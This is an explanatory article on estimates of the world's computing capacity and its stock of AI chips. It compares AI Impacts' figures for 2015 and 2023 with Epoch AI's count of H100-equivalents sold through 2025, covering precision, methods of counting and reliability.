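# Estimates of the World's Computing Capacity and Its Stock of AI Chips

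## What do these estimates count, and how?

An estimate of the world's computing capacity gives the number of operations per second that all existing computers, or all computers of one kind, could perform if they all ran at full speed. Information scientists have made these estimates to track the growth of digital technology. Since the mid-2010s, researchers who study the future of AI have also wanted them, because the amount of hardware in the world limits how large an AI system anyone can train and how many copies of it can run at once.

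AI Impacts, a research project on the long-term course of AI, tried to estimate the capacity of all the world's computers. Its *Global computing capacity* gives a range of 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOPS (floating-point operations per second) for the end of 2015. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, counts only AI chips, meaning processors that companies build or sell mainly for AI work in data centres. Its essay *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gives a total of about 20 million "H100-equivalents" sold by the end of 2025. The H100 is a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022.

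Converting the 20 million into FLOPS and comparing the result with the 2015 range would be a poor measure of ten years of growth. The 2015 range includes phones, laptops and office servers. Epoch AI leaves all of those out, along with the gaming cards that some AI practitioners use. AI Impacts also allowed for old machines going out of service, while Epoch AI adds up sales since 2022 without subtracting retired chips. A chip's speed also depends on the kind of arithmetic it does, which alone can change the result thirtyfold.

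### Operations, precision and peak speed

A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers written with digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. FLOP/s, which AI Impacts writes as FLOPS, is the number of these operations a machine does per second. Older statistics often count instructions per second instead. An instruction is any one step of a program, such as comparing two values or fetching one from memory, so it may involve no floating-point operations or, on some chips, many. AI Impacts treats the two measures as similar, which is accurate enough for a range whose ends differ by a factor of seven, but not for much more precise estimates.

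Every operation also has a precision, the number of bits (binary digits) the chip uses for each number. Fewer bits mean coarser numbers and simpler circuits. As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. AI models still work well with coarse numbers, and developers have moved from 32 bits to 8 or even 4.

Nvidia rates the standard version of the H100 at 67 trillion operations per second at 32 bits, 1,979 trillion at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. According to a footnote in Nvidia's datasheet (2024), the 16-bit and 8-bit ratings assume sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. The "dense" ratings, which exclude this shortcut, are half as high, at about 990 trillion for 16 bits and 1,979 trillion for 8 bits.

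So one chip has legitimate ratings that differ by a factor of thirty. The step from 67 to 990 is much bigger than the rule about halving would predict because the H100 does its 16-bit and 8-bit work in tensor cores, special circuits for multiplying matrices, while the figure of 67 is for its general arithmetic units. Nvidia also rates the tensor cores on TF32, a format that stands in for 32-bit numbers, at a dense speed of about 495 trillion, so even the chip's 32-bit ratings differ by a factor of about seven.

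Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind its total, converts each chip to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing its peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. The number of physical chips is a separate quantity. Epoch AI also puts it at roughly 20 million for late 2025, but the two figures are similar only because chips weaker than the H100 happen to balance the stronger ones.

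Epoch AI chose 8 bits because AI companies now use that format widely, both for training and for inference (running a model after its training). Another format would usually give similar ratios between AI chips, it argues, since peak speed tends to rise in proportion as the number of bits falls. That makes the H100e a fairly safe unit for comparing one AI chip with another. Comparing AI chips with the hardware of 2015 is a different matter, as a stock of exactly 20 million H100s would show:

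| Precision (dense) | One H100, operations per second | 20 million H100s, operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 6.7 × 10^13 | 1.3 × 10^21 |
| 16-bit | 9.9 × 10^14 | 2.0 × 10^22 |
| 8-bit | 2.0 × 10^15 | 4.0 × 10^22 |

At 8 bits this stock has 26 times the capacity at the top of AI Impacts' range for 2015, but at 32 bits it falls inside the range. AI Impacts didn't specify a precision for its figure, though makers of graphics cards at the time usually quoted 32-bit speeds. The 8-bit row is the right one for a language model that runs well on 8-bit numbers, but it overstates the capacity available for a weather simulation that needs more digits.

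All of these are peak speeds, which the arithmetic circuits would reach only if they never had to wait for data from memory or from other chips. In practice they wait a good deal, and Epoch AI calls its own unit an "imperfect proxy" for real performance. Epoch AI's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) has since introduced an index that adds memory and communication between chips to the count of operations. Li then applied the index to the sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit operations per second grew 2.6-fold. The choice of unit therefore affects the growth rate as well as the size of the total.

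Estimates of capacity deliberately ignore the time machines sit idle, because they measure what the hardware could do. In February 2014 the researcher Vipul Naik, whose notes AI Impacts quotes, guessed that all the world's computers could do 10^22 to 10^24 FLOPS at full capacity, but were actually doing about a hundredth of that. AI Impacts thinks the full-capacity numbers are far too high, because that much hardware would have cost an implausible share of the world's income. But if the ratio is even roughly right, whether an estimate accounts for idle time makes a bigger difference than most of the other choices here.

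### Four ways of counting

The most direct method is to take an inventory: count the devices of every kind, multiply each count by the speed of one device, and add up the results. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity* (Hilbert and López, 2012) describes such an inventory for 1986 to 2007, compiled from more than 1,100 sources. It has 60 categories of technology, though many of them, such as vinyl records and newspapers, only store or transmit information. The computing part covers general-purpose machines, from pocket calculators and game consoles to supercomputers, and three kinds of application-specific chip: digital signal processors, such as those in modems; microcontrollers, which run appliances such as microwave ovens; and graphics processing units (GPUs), which draw the picture on a screen.

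Hilbert and López estimated computing capacity at about 2 × 10^20 instructions per second in 2007, up from 7.3 × 10^14 in 1986. General-purpose computing grew by 61% a year and application-specific computing by 86%, so the general-purpose share of capacity fell from 41% in 1986 to 3% in 2007. GPUs overtook microcontrollers as the main source of computing power in the mid-1990s, long before anyone used them much for AI.

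The scope of the question therefore matters about as much as the unit. The general-purpose figure alone is the right one for how much computing power people could direct to tasks of their choice in 2007. Hilbert and López (2011), in *The world's technological capacity to store, communicate, and compute information*, put it at 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second, about one-thirtieth of the total. The total is itself incomplete. Hilbert and López considered their list of general-purpose computers complete, but they included only the three most prominent sorts of application-specific chip, because these were enough to show what they wanted to show, that such chips had more capacity than general-purpose machines and that the gap was widening. The estimates count idle machines in full, since López and Hilbert (2012), in *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World's Technological Capacity*,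 give computation as "maximum installed capacity".

Hilbert and López used about 300 sources for computation alone. Another method takes much less work. It multiplies what buyers spent on hardware by the hardware's price-performance, the computing capacity that one dollar buys. Hilbert and López discuss an example from 2011, in which Short, Bohn and Baru estimated the work of company servers from spending on servers and benchmark results per dollar. AI Impacts' range for 2015 also comes mainly from this method. AI Impacts priced the cheapest hardware of early 2015 at $3 per billion FLOPS, so $100 billion would buy about 3.3 × 10^19 FLOPS. That price is the weak point, because few buyers get as much computing per dollar as the best graphics card offers, and part of the price of a laptop pays for the screen and the battery.

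Epoch AI also starts from money, but it uses the seller's revenue. For Nvidia, it takes the revenue from AI computing hardware that the company reports each quarter, splits it among the chip models on sale, and divides each part by an estimated price per chip. It then multiplies the number of chips of each model by that model's published speed to get capacity. An error in the price causes an error in the count. Epoch AI estimates that the average price of an H100 or its close relative the H200 in 2024 was between $25,000 and $32,000, so $10 billion of revenue could mean anywhere from about 310,000 to 400,000 chips. Multiplying spending by price-performance has a further source of error, because the estimator has to guess what kind of hardware the money bought.

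Researchers can also take a census of data centres, estimating the capacity of each site and adding up the results. Epoch AI does the first step for the largest sites. It estimates that SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and 200,000 by February 2025. A census shows where and when capacity existed, which a company's revenue cannot, but it misses sites that researchers haven't found. Epoch AI's data on GPU clusters cover an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's total, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Global AI Compute Is Doubling Every 7 Months*. A census is therefore most useful as a lower bound, which is how Epoch AI uses it for Amazon's Trainium chips, the part of its sales data that it trusts least.

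### Stock and flow

Sales figures describe a flow, the hardware that buyers add in a quarter or a year. Capacity is a stock, the hardware that exists at a given time. To get the stock, take the spending of each past year, multiply it by what a dollar bought in that year and by the share of that hardware still working, and add up the years:

$$\text{stock}_T = \sum_{k \ge 0} \text{spending}_{T-k} \times \text{price-performance}_{T-k} \times \text{share still working}_k$$

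Here T is the present year and k is the age of the hardware in years.

Suppose that all hardware lasts exactly three years. If purchases of capacity are the same every year, the stock is 3 times this year's purchases, because those of the previous two years are still working. If purchases instead grow 2.5-fold every year, last year's were 0.4 of this year's and those of the year before were 0.16, so the stock is 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 = 1.56 times this year's purchases. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found about this growth rate for AI chips since 2024 in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

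When purchases of hardware grow fast, its lifetime has little effect on the total stock. If purchases are constant, a lifetime of six years instead of three doubles the stock. If they grow 2.5-fold a year, the longer lifetime only raises the stock from 1.56 to 1.66 times the latest year's purchases, and hardware that never wore out would raise it to 1.67. Epoch AI thinks that Nvidia's chips typically last between three and six years, so it can leave retirements out of its count with little error. Lifetime matters more at slower growth rates. With purchases growing 25% a year, a six-year life gives about 50% more hardware than a three-year life. AI Impacts points out that, oddly, the same arithmetic means that faster growth implies a smaller stock for a given amount of spending this year.

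When purchases grow at a steady rate, the stock is a fixed multiple of them and grows at the same rate, so researchers can estimate its growth from sales figures. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* reports growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, based on a trend that Epoch AI fitted to quarterly sales. This method doesn't work while the growth rate of purchases is changing. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the first year after a sudden slowdown of that size, the stock would still triple because it starts from such a small base.

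Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 fit the formula reasonably well. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* reports that Nvidia sold 2.96 million H100e in the last quarter of that year, 65.5% of the total for the five largest chip designers. The five therefore sold about 4.5 million that quarter, and the stock of 20 million was 4.4 times as large. Steady growth of 2.5-fold a year, or 26% a quarter, would give a multiple of 4.9 if no chips retired. The actual multiple is probably a little lower because sales grew much faster in 2023, which left less old hardware in the total.

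## How did AI Impacts estimate the world's computing capacity?

AI Impacts (2016) began its estimate for all computers by rejecting Vipul Naik's much higher range of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOPS because of how much the hardware would cost. Naik (2014) had called the range a "guesstimate" in research notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and thought the energy costs of running all the computers at once would be prohibitive.

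The cheapest hardware AI Impacts knew of was GPUs, at $3 per GFLOPS (a billion FLOPS). If hardware lasts three years, that comes to $1 per GFLOPS per year. Maintaining 10^22 FLOPS, the low end of Naik's range, would cost $10 trillion a year. Gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, was about $80 trillion. So Naik's range implied that the world was spending between 13% and 1,300% of its output on computers.

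Grace (2016), writing for AI Impacts a few weeks later, made the same argument using wealth instead of output. After two more years of growth, Naik's range would have tripled, and at $3 per GFLOPS the hardware would be worth 40% to 4,000% of the world's wealth. Grace also considered whether large projects might pay much less for computing. Titan, a supercomputer made of GPUs and ordinary processors, didn't seem to cost less per operation than the GPUs inside it.

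The bottom of Naik's range roughly matches the old trend. If the 2007 total in Hilbert and López's inventory had kept growing at 86% a year, the earlier rate for application-specific chips, it would have reached roughly 10^22 after six or seven years. The rest of the range may come from a misreading. The inventory's figure for general-purpose computers is their installed capacity, but Naik took it as the amount of computing people did and put total capacity at a hundred times that amount. Installed capacity already includes idle time, so scaling it up would count that time twice.

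### From spending to capacity

For its own estimate, AI Impacts worked from what the world spends on hardware:

1. Buyers spent very roughly $300 billion to $1,500 billion on hardware in 2015.
2. At $3 per GFLOPS, that money buys 10^20 to 5 × 10^20 FLOPS.
3. If hardware lasts three years and purchases are the same each year, the stock is three times as large, or 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21.
4. Several of these assumptions are crude, and AI Impacts guessed that correcting them would lower the answer by less than a factor of four. It divided the bottom of the range by four, which gives 7.5 × 10^19, and left the top alone.
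5. The new bottom was below the inventory for 2007. AI Impacts thought it unlikely that the world had less hardware in 2015 than in 2007, so it raised the bottom to 2 × 10^20.

The guess in step 4 combines errors in both directions. Purchases were probably smaller in 2013 and 2014 than in 2015, and a lot of hardware isn't the cheapest available, both of which mean less capacity. But hardware may last longer than three years, and prices had probably fallen a little since early 2015, which would mean more capacity.

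Step 5 relies on the inventory, so AI Impacts also checked its cost. At a 2007 price of about $5 per billion instructions per second, the whole inventory would have been worth $1 trillion, or 1.5% of that year's gross world product, which is believable. The final range for 2015 implies yearly spending of 0.3% to 1.9% of gross world product.

### How good is the 2016 range?

The spending figures are unreliable. Most of them come from the data company Statista, which reported $418 billion for 2012 but $987 billion for 2013, and AI Impacts couldn't explain the jump. A separate Statista forecast for 2016 was about $447 billion. For 2009, the market research firm Research and Markets reported $193 billion, while Statista's figure seemed to be about $320 billion. AI Impacts therefore chose a range wide enough to cover most of the disagreement, with an upper end of $1,500 billion, well above any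 figure it cites.

The price is a bigger problem, because it probably contains two errors that have opposite effects. Pricing everything as if it were the cheapest hardware makes the estimate too high. But $3 per GFLOPS also looks much too high for a GPU, which would make the estimate too low. A reader commented on the page that a 2017 Xbox does 6 teraflops, or 6,000 GFLOPS. At $3 per GFLOPS, that much computing capacity would cost $18,000, but Microsoft sold the console for about $500. Two years of falling prices can't account for most of that gap. AI Impacts may have had a higher precision in mind, or sustained speed rather than peak speed, but at the 32-bit peak speeds that makers usually quote, its price is too high by a factor of ten or more.

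This also weakens the case against Naik. At 20 cents per GFLOPS, more than twice the Xbox's price per GFLOPS, 10^22 FLOPS would have cost about $700 billion a year, or 0.8% of gross world product, which is within AI Impacts' own range for spending. Cost therefore doesn't rule out 10^22 FLOPS, though it still rules out 10^24, which would have taken about 80% of gross world product.

AI Impacts' range also implies that capacity grew by only 0% to 25% a year after 2007, far more slowly than before. (The low end is 0% because AI Impacts used the 2007 inventory as its floor.) Grace presented this slowdown as a new puzzle that came with solving the old one. AI Impacts found such a large change surprising and wasn't sure what could have caused it. It suggested that hardware prices might have stopped falling so fast, or that spending might have dropped because extra hardware no longer brought large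 returns.

I suspect much of the slowdown is an artefact of the prices.

AI Impacts' price estimates fell by only 40% in eight years, from $5 per billion instructions in 2007 to $3 per billion FLOPS in 2015. With prices that flat, capacity can't grow much faster than spending. If the 2015 price was too high, capacity grew faster than these prices imply. *GenAI's Impact on Computing Power* (Azhar, Candelon and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the world's computing supply had grown about 60% a year since the 1970s. But it compared only 1971 with 2023, so its average could include a slow decade after 2007.

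AI Impacts now warns at the top of the page that the page is out of date and may have been inaccurate even for 2015, because of new information that hasn't yet been added. AI Impacts doesn't specify that information there, but it refers readers to a later estimate, which covers only GPUs and TPUs (Google's AI chips).

### GPUs and TPUs in early 2023

AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) also starts from spending, but instead of multiplying one year's purchases by three, it applies the full stock formula to GPUs, year by year. The best guess for GPUs is 3.95 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Each bound combines assumptions that all push the same way:

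| | Lower bound | Best guess | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU spending before 2017 | Exponential growth | Slow linear growth | Constant from 2010 |
| GPU spending in 2023 | Same as 2022 | Continued fast linear growth | Exponential growth |
| FLOP/s per dollar | Trend for machine-learning GPUs | Trend for all GPUs | Trend for the best-value GPUs |
| GPU lifetime | 3 years on average | 6 years on average | All GPUs since 2010 still work |
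| GPU capacity, FLOP/s | 1.40 × 10^21 | 3.95 × 10^21 | 7.71 × 10^21 |
| TPU capacity, FLOP/s | 9 × 10^18 | 2.93 × 10^19 | 6.3 × 10^19 |
| Total, FLOP/s | 1.41 × 10^21 | 3.98 × 10^21 | 7.77 × 10^21 |

The price-performance trends come from a 2022 study by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, who collected the prices and speeds of many GPUs. Using the trend for all GPUs corrects one of the main faults of the 2016 estimate, which assumed that every purchase was a bargain. The evidence on lifetimes is much weaker, and AI Impacts calls this part "highly speculative". The six-year average comes from anecdotal claims that GPUs last five years with heavy use and seven or more with moderate use. The three-year average comes from a study of the GPUs in the Titan supercomputer.

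AI Impacts based its TPU estimate on one figure reported by Google, the 9 × 10^18 FLOP/s of TPU capacity at its data centre in Oklahoma. Six other Google data centres also seemed to have TPUs. For the lower bound, AI Impacts counted only Oklahoma, and for the upper bound it assumed all seven sites had as much capacity as Oklahoma. For its best guess, it assumed all seven had the same number of chips, but that the other six had older, slower models.

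AI Impacts added these TPU figures to the GPU figures even though the GPU figures are for 32-bit precision and the TPU figures are for bf16, a 16-bit format. It argued that the two are similar enough because bf16 covers the same range of large and small numbers as the 32-bit format, but that range has no bearing on speed. The mistake has little effect on the total, since TPUs make up less than 1% of it. Using 32-bit figures for GPUs matters more, because it understates how fast newer GPUs can run AI models at lower precision.

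The market reports are the weakest input. AI Impacts relied on consulting firms' paywalled reports for the size of the GPU market from 2017 to 2022, so it couldn't see how the firms reached their numbers or exactly what they counted. From a free sample of one report, it inferred that the figures include integrated GPUs, which share a chip with a device's main processor, as in Apple's products. If they don't, the estimate could be much too low. All three columns of the table use these reports, so an error in the reports could put the true figure outside the bounds.

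In December 2024 AI Impacts added a note that the analysis had not distinguished typical from maximum performance, and that its figures were probably for the maximum. That would make the total a peak figure, like Epoch AI's.

As a check, AI Impacts compared its total with the training of PaLM, a large language model that Google announced in 2022. Google used 2.56 × 10^24 operations over 64 days, which is about 4.6 × 10^17 per second, or 0.01% of the estimated capacity. AI Impacts thought this share was plausible, but 0.1% or 0.001% would also have been plausible, so the check could only have caught an enormous error.

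Comparing the 2023 total with the 2016 estimate doesn't measure how much capacity had grown since 2015, because the two cover different hardware. The 2016 estimate is for all computers, while the 2023 estimate includes gaming cards and the GPUs inside laptops and phones but excludes CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run most software. At 32-bit precision, the 2023 total equals about 60 million H100s, but Nvidia had only recently started selling that chip, so most of the capacity must have been in other hardware.

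The estimate for GPUs is better evidence against Naik than the cost argument. GPUs were already the largest source of computing power in 2007, but even the upper bound for all GPUs in 2023 is below 10^22, Naik's minimum for all computers in 2014. If Naik were right, CPUs and other chips would have to make up the difference, and a good deal more to account for growth since 2014.

### Has anyone counted all computers since?

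No one seems to have published a worked-out estimate for all computing hardware since 2016. The reader who mentioned the Xbox estimated 1.5 to 3 × 10^19 FLOPS for November 2021, which is less than the inventory's total for 2007. This figure is too low because the reader took a typical personal computer to do about 3 teraflops but wrote this as 3 × 10^9 FLOPS instead of 3 × 10^12. With that corrected, 4 billion computers would have 1.2 × 10^22 FLOPS, which is probably too high, since the 4 billion include phones.

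The most careful later work covers servers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, multiplies each year's server shipments by the average speed of a server, adds up six years of the results, and includes supercomputers. Its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) gives a world total of 6.15 × 10^20 FLOPS at 32 bits for 2021. *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024 年）* (2025), a later report in the same series, gives 1.4 × 10^21 for 2023, with 63% of it in AI servers. The translators of CAICT's *White Paper on China’s Computing Power Development Index* (2021) point out that its general-purpose figures leave out PCs, phones and other personal devices.

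Based on these figures, the bottom of AI Impacts' range for 2015 seems too low. CAICT reports average growth of 39% a year from 2016 to 2023, which implies that servers and supercomputers had about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOPS in 2016. A total of only 2 × 10^20 FLOPS for all computers would leave very little for the world's PCs, consoles and phones. Servers and mainframes had just 3% of general-purpose capacity in 2007, according to Hilbert and López.

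The Chip Letter's *Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources* gives a rougher estimate of the 64-bit computing capacity of supercomputers and public cloud services in 2023. It excludes consumer devices on the grounds that getting billions of them to work on one problem would be too hard.

Other recent totals are guesses. *the singularity* (2025), a blog post, puts all artificial computation, including phones, at the equivalent of 30 million H100s, but gives no derivation. The economist Brad DeLong suggests about 10^22 8-bit operations per second for 2026, most of them in phones and PCs (*Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs*, 2026). That is almost certainly too low, because the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counts for the end of 2025 could alone perform 4 × 10^22 operations per second.

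## How does Epoch AI count the world's AI chips, and how many are there?

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI works out most of its counts from revenue and prices. Nvidia's count matters most because its chips make up over 60% of the total capacity. Epoch AI also has better evidence for Nvidia than for any other company.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

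Epoch AI starts its calculation for Nvidia, given in full in its *Methodology*, with the quarterly revenue that Nvidia calls "Compute". This covers AI chips and servers, but not the cables and switches that connect them. Compute revenue was $111 billion for the nine months to October 2025. Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of this revenue is for hardware and the rest is for software and cloud services.

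Nvidia doesn't regularly publish how this revenue splits among its chip models, but its executives often describe the split when they present results. For example, they said that Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, made up "nearly 70%" of compute revenue in the quarter ending in April 2025. Epoch AI takes the average price of each model from press reports and analysts' figures.

For example, Epoch AI estimated how many B300s, an upgraded Blackwell chip, were sold in the third quarter of 2025 by dividing revenue by price. It started from the price of the earlier B200, which it puts at $33,000 to $42,000, and added 10% to 20%, mostly for extra memory, to get a range of $38,000 to $49,000. At $43,000 per chip, revenue of about $23 billion implies 541,067 chips. Each does about 2.53 times as many dense 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so together they equal about 1.37 million H100e.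 At their rated 1,400 watts each, the chips could draw 0.76 gigawatts, and the data centres that house them would need roughly twice as much.

Epoch AI keeps the six digits only to avoid rounding errors when it adds up the rows. Its 90% interval for this row is 461,000 to 638,000 chips. Most intervals in the database are wider, with an upper bound about twice the lower bound.

Nvidia sells some of its chips inside complete servers, so part of its compute revenue comes from other components. Dividing all of that revenue by the price of a bare chip would overestimate the number of chips. The error is limited because other companies, such as Dell, assemble most of the servers. Epoch AI accounts for it by widening its price ranges and, in some cases, raising them.

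### Google, Amazon and Huawei

Google designs its TPUs with the chip company Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture and sells them to Google. Epoch AI therefore starts with Broadcom's AI revenue and subtracts revenue from networking products and other customers, which leaves an estimated $12 billion or so for TPUs in 2025. To estimate the price of each chip, it adds up the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and other parts, then adds Broadcom's profit. The TPUv7 costs roughly $5,000 to make. If Broadcom keeps 60% of the sale price, Google pays about $12,000.

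Google gets more capacity per dollar than Nvidia's customers do, partly because it does much of the design itself. At these prices, $1 billion buys about 190,000 H100e of TPUv7s but only about 59,000 H100e of B300s. A $1 billion error in Epoch AI's estimate of Google's share of Broadcom's revenue would therefore change the total about three times as much as an equal error in its estimate of Nvidia's revenue.

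For Amazon's Trainium2, Epoch AI now relies on the company's statement in February 2026 that more than 1.4 million had "landed". For Huawei, it combines analysts' estimates, which disagree widely. It settled on about 800,000 Ascend chips for 2025, while the US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000. Epoch AI suspects that the department counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei amounts to only 530,000 H100e, so a large error in it would have little effect on the world total. For AMD and the Chinese company Cambricon, Epoch AI uses revenue again.

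### The total

The first three totals below are sums of the quarterly estimates that Epoch AI published in January 2026. The fourth is Epoch AI's own rounded figure from May 2026.

| End of year | H100e sold since the start of 2022 | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 million | |
| 2023 | 1.6 million | 5.6-fold |
| 2024 | 6.9 million | 4.4-fold |
| 2025 | about 20 million | 2.9-fold |

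Nvidia's chips account for 4.7 million of the 6.9 million at the end of 2024. The early totals are too low, because the data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, late 2022 for Google and 2024 for everyone else. That makes the growth in 2023 and 2024 look faster than it was. The total for all companies grew 4.4-fold in 2024, while the total for Nvidia and Google alone grew 3.6-fold.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100e. It was released on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, only days after the date the 20 million figure applies to. The figures differ mainly because the latest Nvidia results available in January covered sales only up to October 2025.

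Chips also take time to install. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took only weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale when it ships chips to a server maker, well before a data centre receives them, so one quarter seems a reasonable guess for the whole delay from sale to use.

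Epoch AI last updated the sales database on 24 November 2026, according to its *AI chips*. The five largest designers sold 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since then, a rough extrapolation puts the total sold at about 42 million H100e by the end of September 2026 and about 53 million by the end of the year.

Recent TPU sales fit that growth rate. Venkat Somala and You estimate in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. These chips had a combined capacity of 2 million H100e, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments and about 2.5 times Epoch AI's estimate for the same quarter of 2025.

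### Two growth rates

Epoch AI gives two growth rates for quarterly sales, 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A two-year forecast would show 11-fold growth at the first rate and about 6-fold at the second.

The 3.3-fold growth rate has a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1, but it comes from fitting a single exponential trend to sales that didn't follow one. Nvidia's sales were almost flat in 2022, rising from about 71,000 H100e in the second quarter to 77,000 in the fourth. They then grew nearly sixfold, to 450,000 in the last quarter of 2023, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Growth has since been slower and much steadier. The 3.3-fold rate is an average over these three periods and doesn't describe any of them well. The confidence interval doesn't account for these changes in growth, because it assumes that one trend held throughout.

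Epoch AI says that the makers missing from its data before 2024 accounted for less than 10% of production in early 2024. That looks too low, since they make up about 25% of the capacity sold that quarter in its own January table. But fitting the same kind of trend to Nvidia's sales alone also gives growth of 3.3-fold a year, so the missing data don't seem to have distorted the growth rate.

The 2.5-fold figure is the better starting point for forecasting, though growth may have slowed further. Epoch AI found some evidence of this, but it wasn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of Rubin, its next generation, by the end of its July quarter.

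Nearly all of the recent growth in the computing capacity Nvidia sells came from better chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia sold about 1.07 million AI chips in the third quarter of 2024 and 1.03 million a year later, yet their combined capacity rose 2.9-fold. At the database's prices, customers spent 1.7 times as much and got 1.7 times as much capacity per dollar. The gain in capacity per dollar was unusually large because Blackwell replaced Hopper (the H100's generation) during that year. Historically, capacity per dollar has improved by about 30% a year, which would give 2.2-fold growth in capacity with the same growth in spending.

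### How reliable are the counts?

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China through October. (Huang said 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.) Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Huang's figures come to about 0.9 million H100e more than the model's, or roughly 5% of the world total at the time.

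That is good agreement, but the Hopper figure isn't an independent test. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 the team found a bug that made the model use higher prices than intended. Fixing it would have raised the Hopper count further above Huang's number, so the team raised its price assumptions, which kept the count almost the same.

Huang also said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's split of Nvidia's revenue attributes $126 billion to Hopper, which would be 5 million chips at that price. Huang may have rounded, or some of the $126 billion may have paid for other products. Epoch AI hasn't fully resolved this discrepancy or the 15% shortfall in its Blackwell count.

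Epoch AI's estimates for the other makers have changed much more. It first put Trainium2 at about 2.5 million chips, and said in its January table that it was "relatively confident" the number was above 2 million. After Amazon's statement, it cut the estimate to 1.4 million. In January it had also raised its estimate of TPU capacity by 36%, because experts advised that Google switches production to new models faster than Epoch AI had assumed. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only 5%, and its estimate of spending on them by 3%. An estimate of how many chips a company bought can therefore be nearly right while the estimate of their capacity is far off.

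The Trainium cut removed about 0.7 million H100e and the TPU revision added about 0.8 million, so the world total barely changed. This was partly luck, but each correction was also only about 4% of the 20 million total.

The database also leaves some chips out. Epoch AI thinks chips from makers it doesn't track provide less than 10% of the world's capacity, partly because it judges that a maker as large as AMD would have attracted more attention. These makers include Meta, which has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, most of them weak, as well as Microsoft, Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI also omits Amazon's newer Trainium3 chips. Morgan Stanley had forecast production of about 180,000 of them in 2025. Counting retired chips makes the total too high, but only slightly, because all the chips sold in 2022 and 2023 make up only 8% of the 20 million.

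Data centres offer a separate check. From satellite images and Amazon's statements, Epoch AI estimates that two sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, had about 1 million Trainium2 chips online at the end of 2025. That figure was consistent with a total of either 1.4 million or 2.5 million, because Epoch AI had to guess what share of all Trainium2 chips the two sites held. When it later modelled that share explicitly, it estimated a total of 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million.

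The check is weaker still for the world as a whole. SpaceXAI's two Colossus data centres had about 550,000 H100e. Together with those two sites, they come to about 1.25 million H100e, or 8% of the 16 million thought to be running. Finding these sites shows that large numbers of chips are in use, but not whether the world total is 15 or 25 million.

Errors in the sales figures probably matter less than the installation delay. No known discrepancy in the counts exceeds about 10% of the total, while lengthening the assumed delay from three months to six lowers the estimate of running capacity by a quarter.

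### Is H100e still the right unit?

Even a perfect count of H100e could miss much of the improvement in AI hardware. In one year, 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold, but Li found with the Inference Performance Index that agentic inference grew 4.6-fold. The average H100e could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier.

This is possible because a language model writes its output piece by piece, and the chip must fetch large amounts of the model's data from memory for each piece. The arithmetic circuits often sit idle until the data arrive, so faster arithmetic alone doesn't help much. A long agentic task adds to the load because the system has to keep a growing record of the work in memory. Large models also run across many chips, which must exchange results quickly.

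H100e does not account for a chip's memory or its connections to other chips. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the H100, but Epoch AI counts each as exactly one H100e because their arithmetic speeds are similar. Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips in racks of 72 with fast connections between them, but those connections do not increase the H100e count.

H100e remains a useful measure for training, where chips can process many pieces of text at once and arithmetic is more often the limit. It probably understates recent growth in the number of AI agents the world's hardware could run. The new index is also limited because its result depends on the kind of task. The 4.6-fold growth is for agentic inference, and the chips' capacity for other uses could have grown more slowly.

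### Why is AI Impacts' total for 2023 so much larger?

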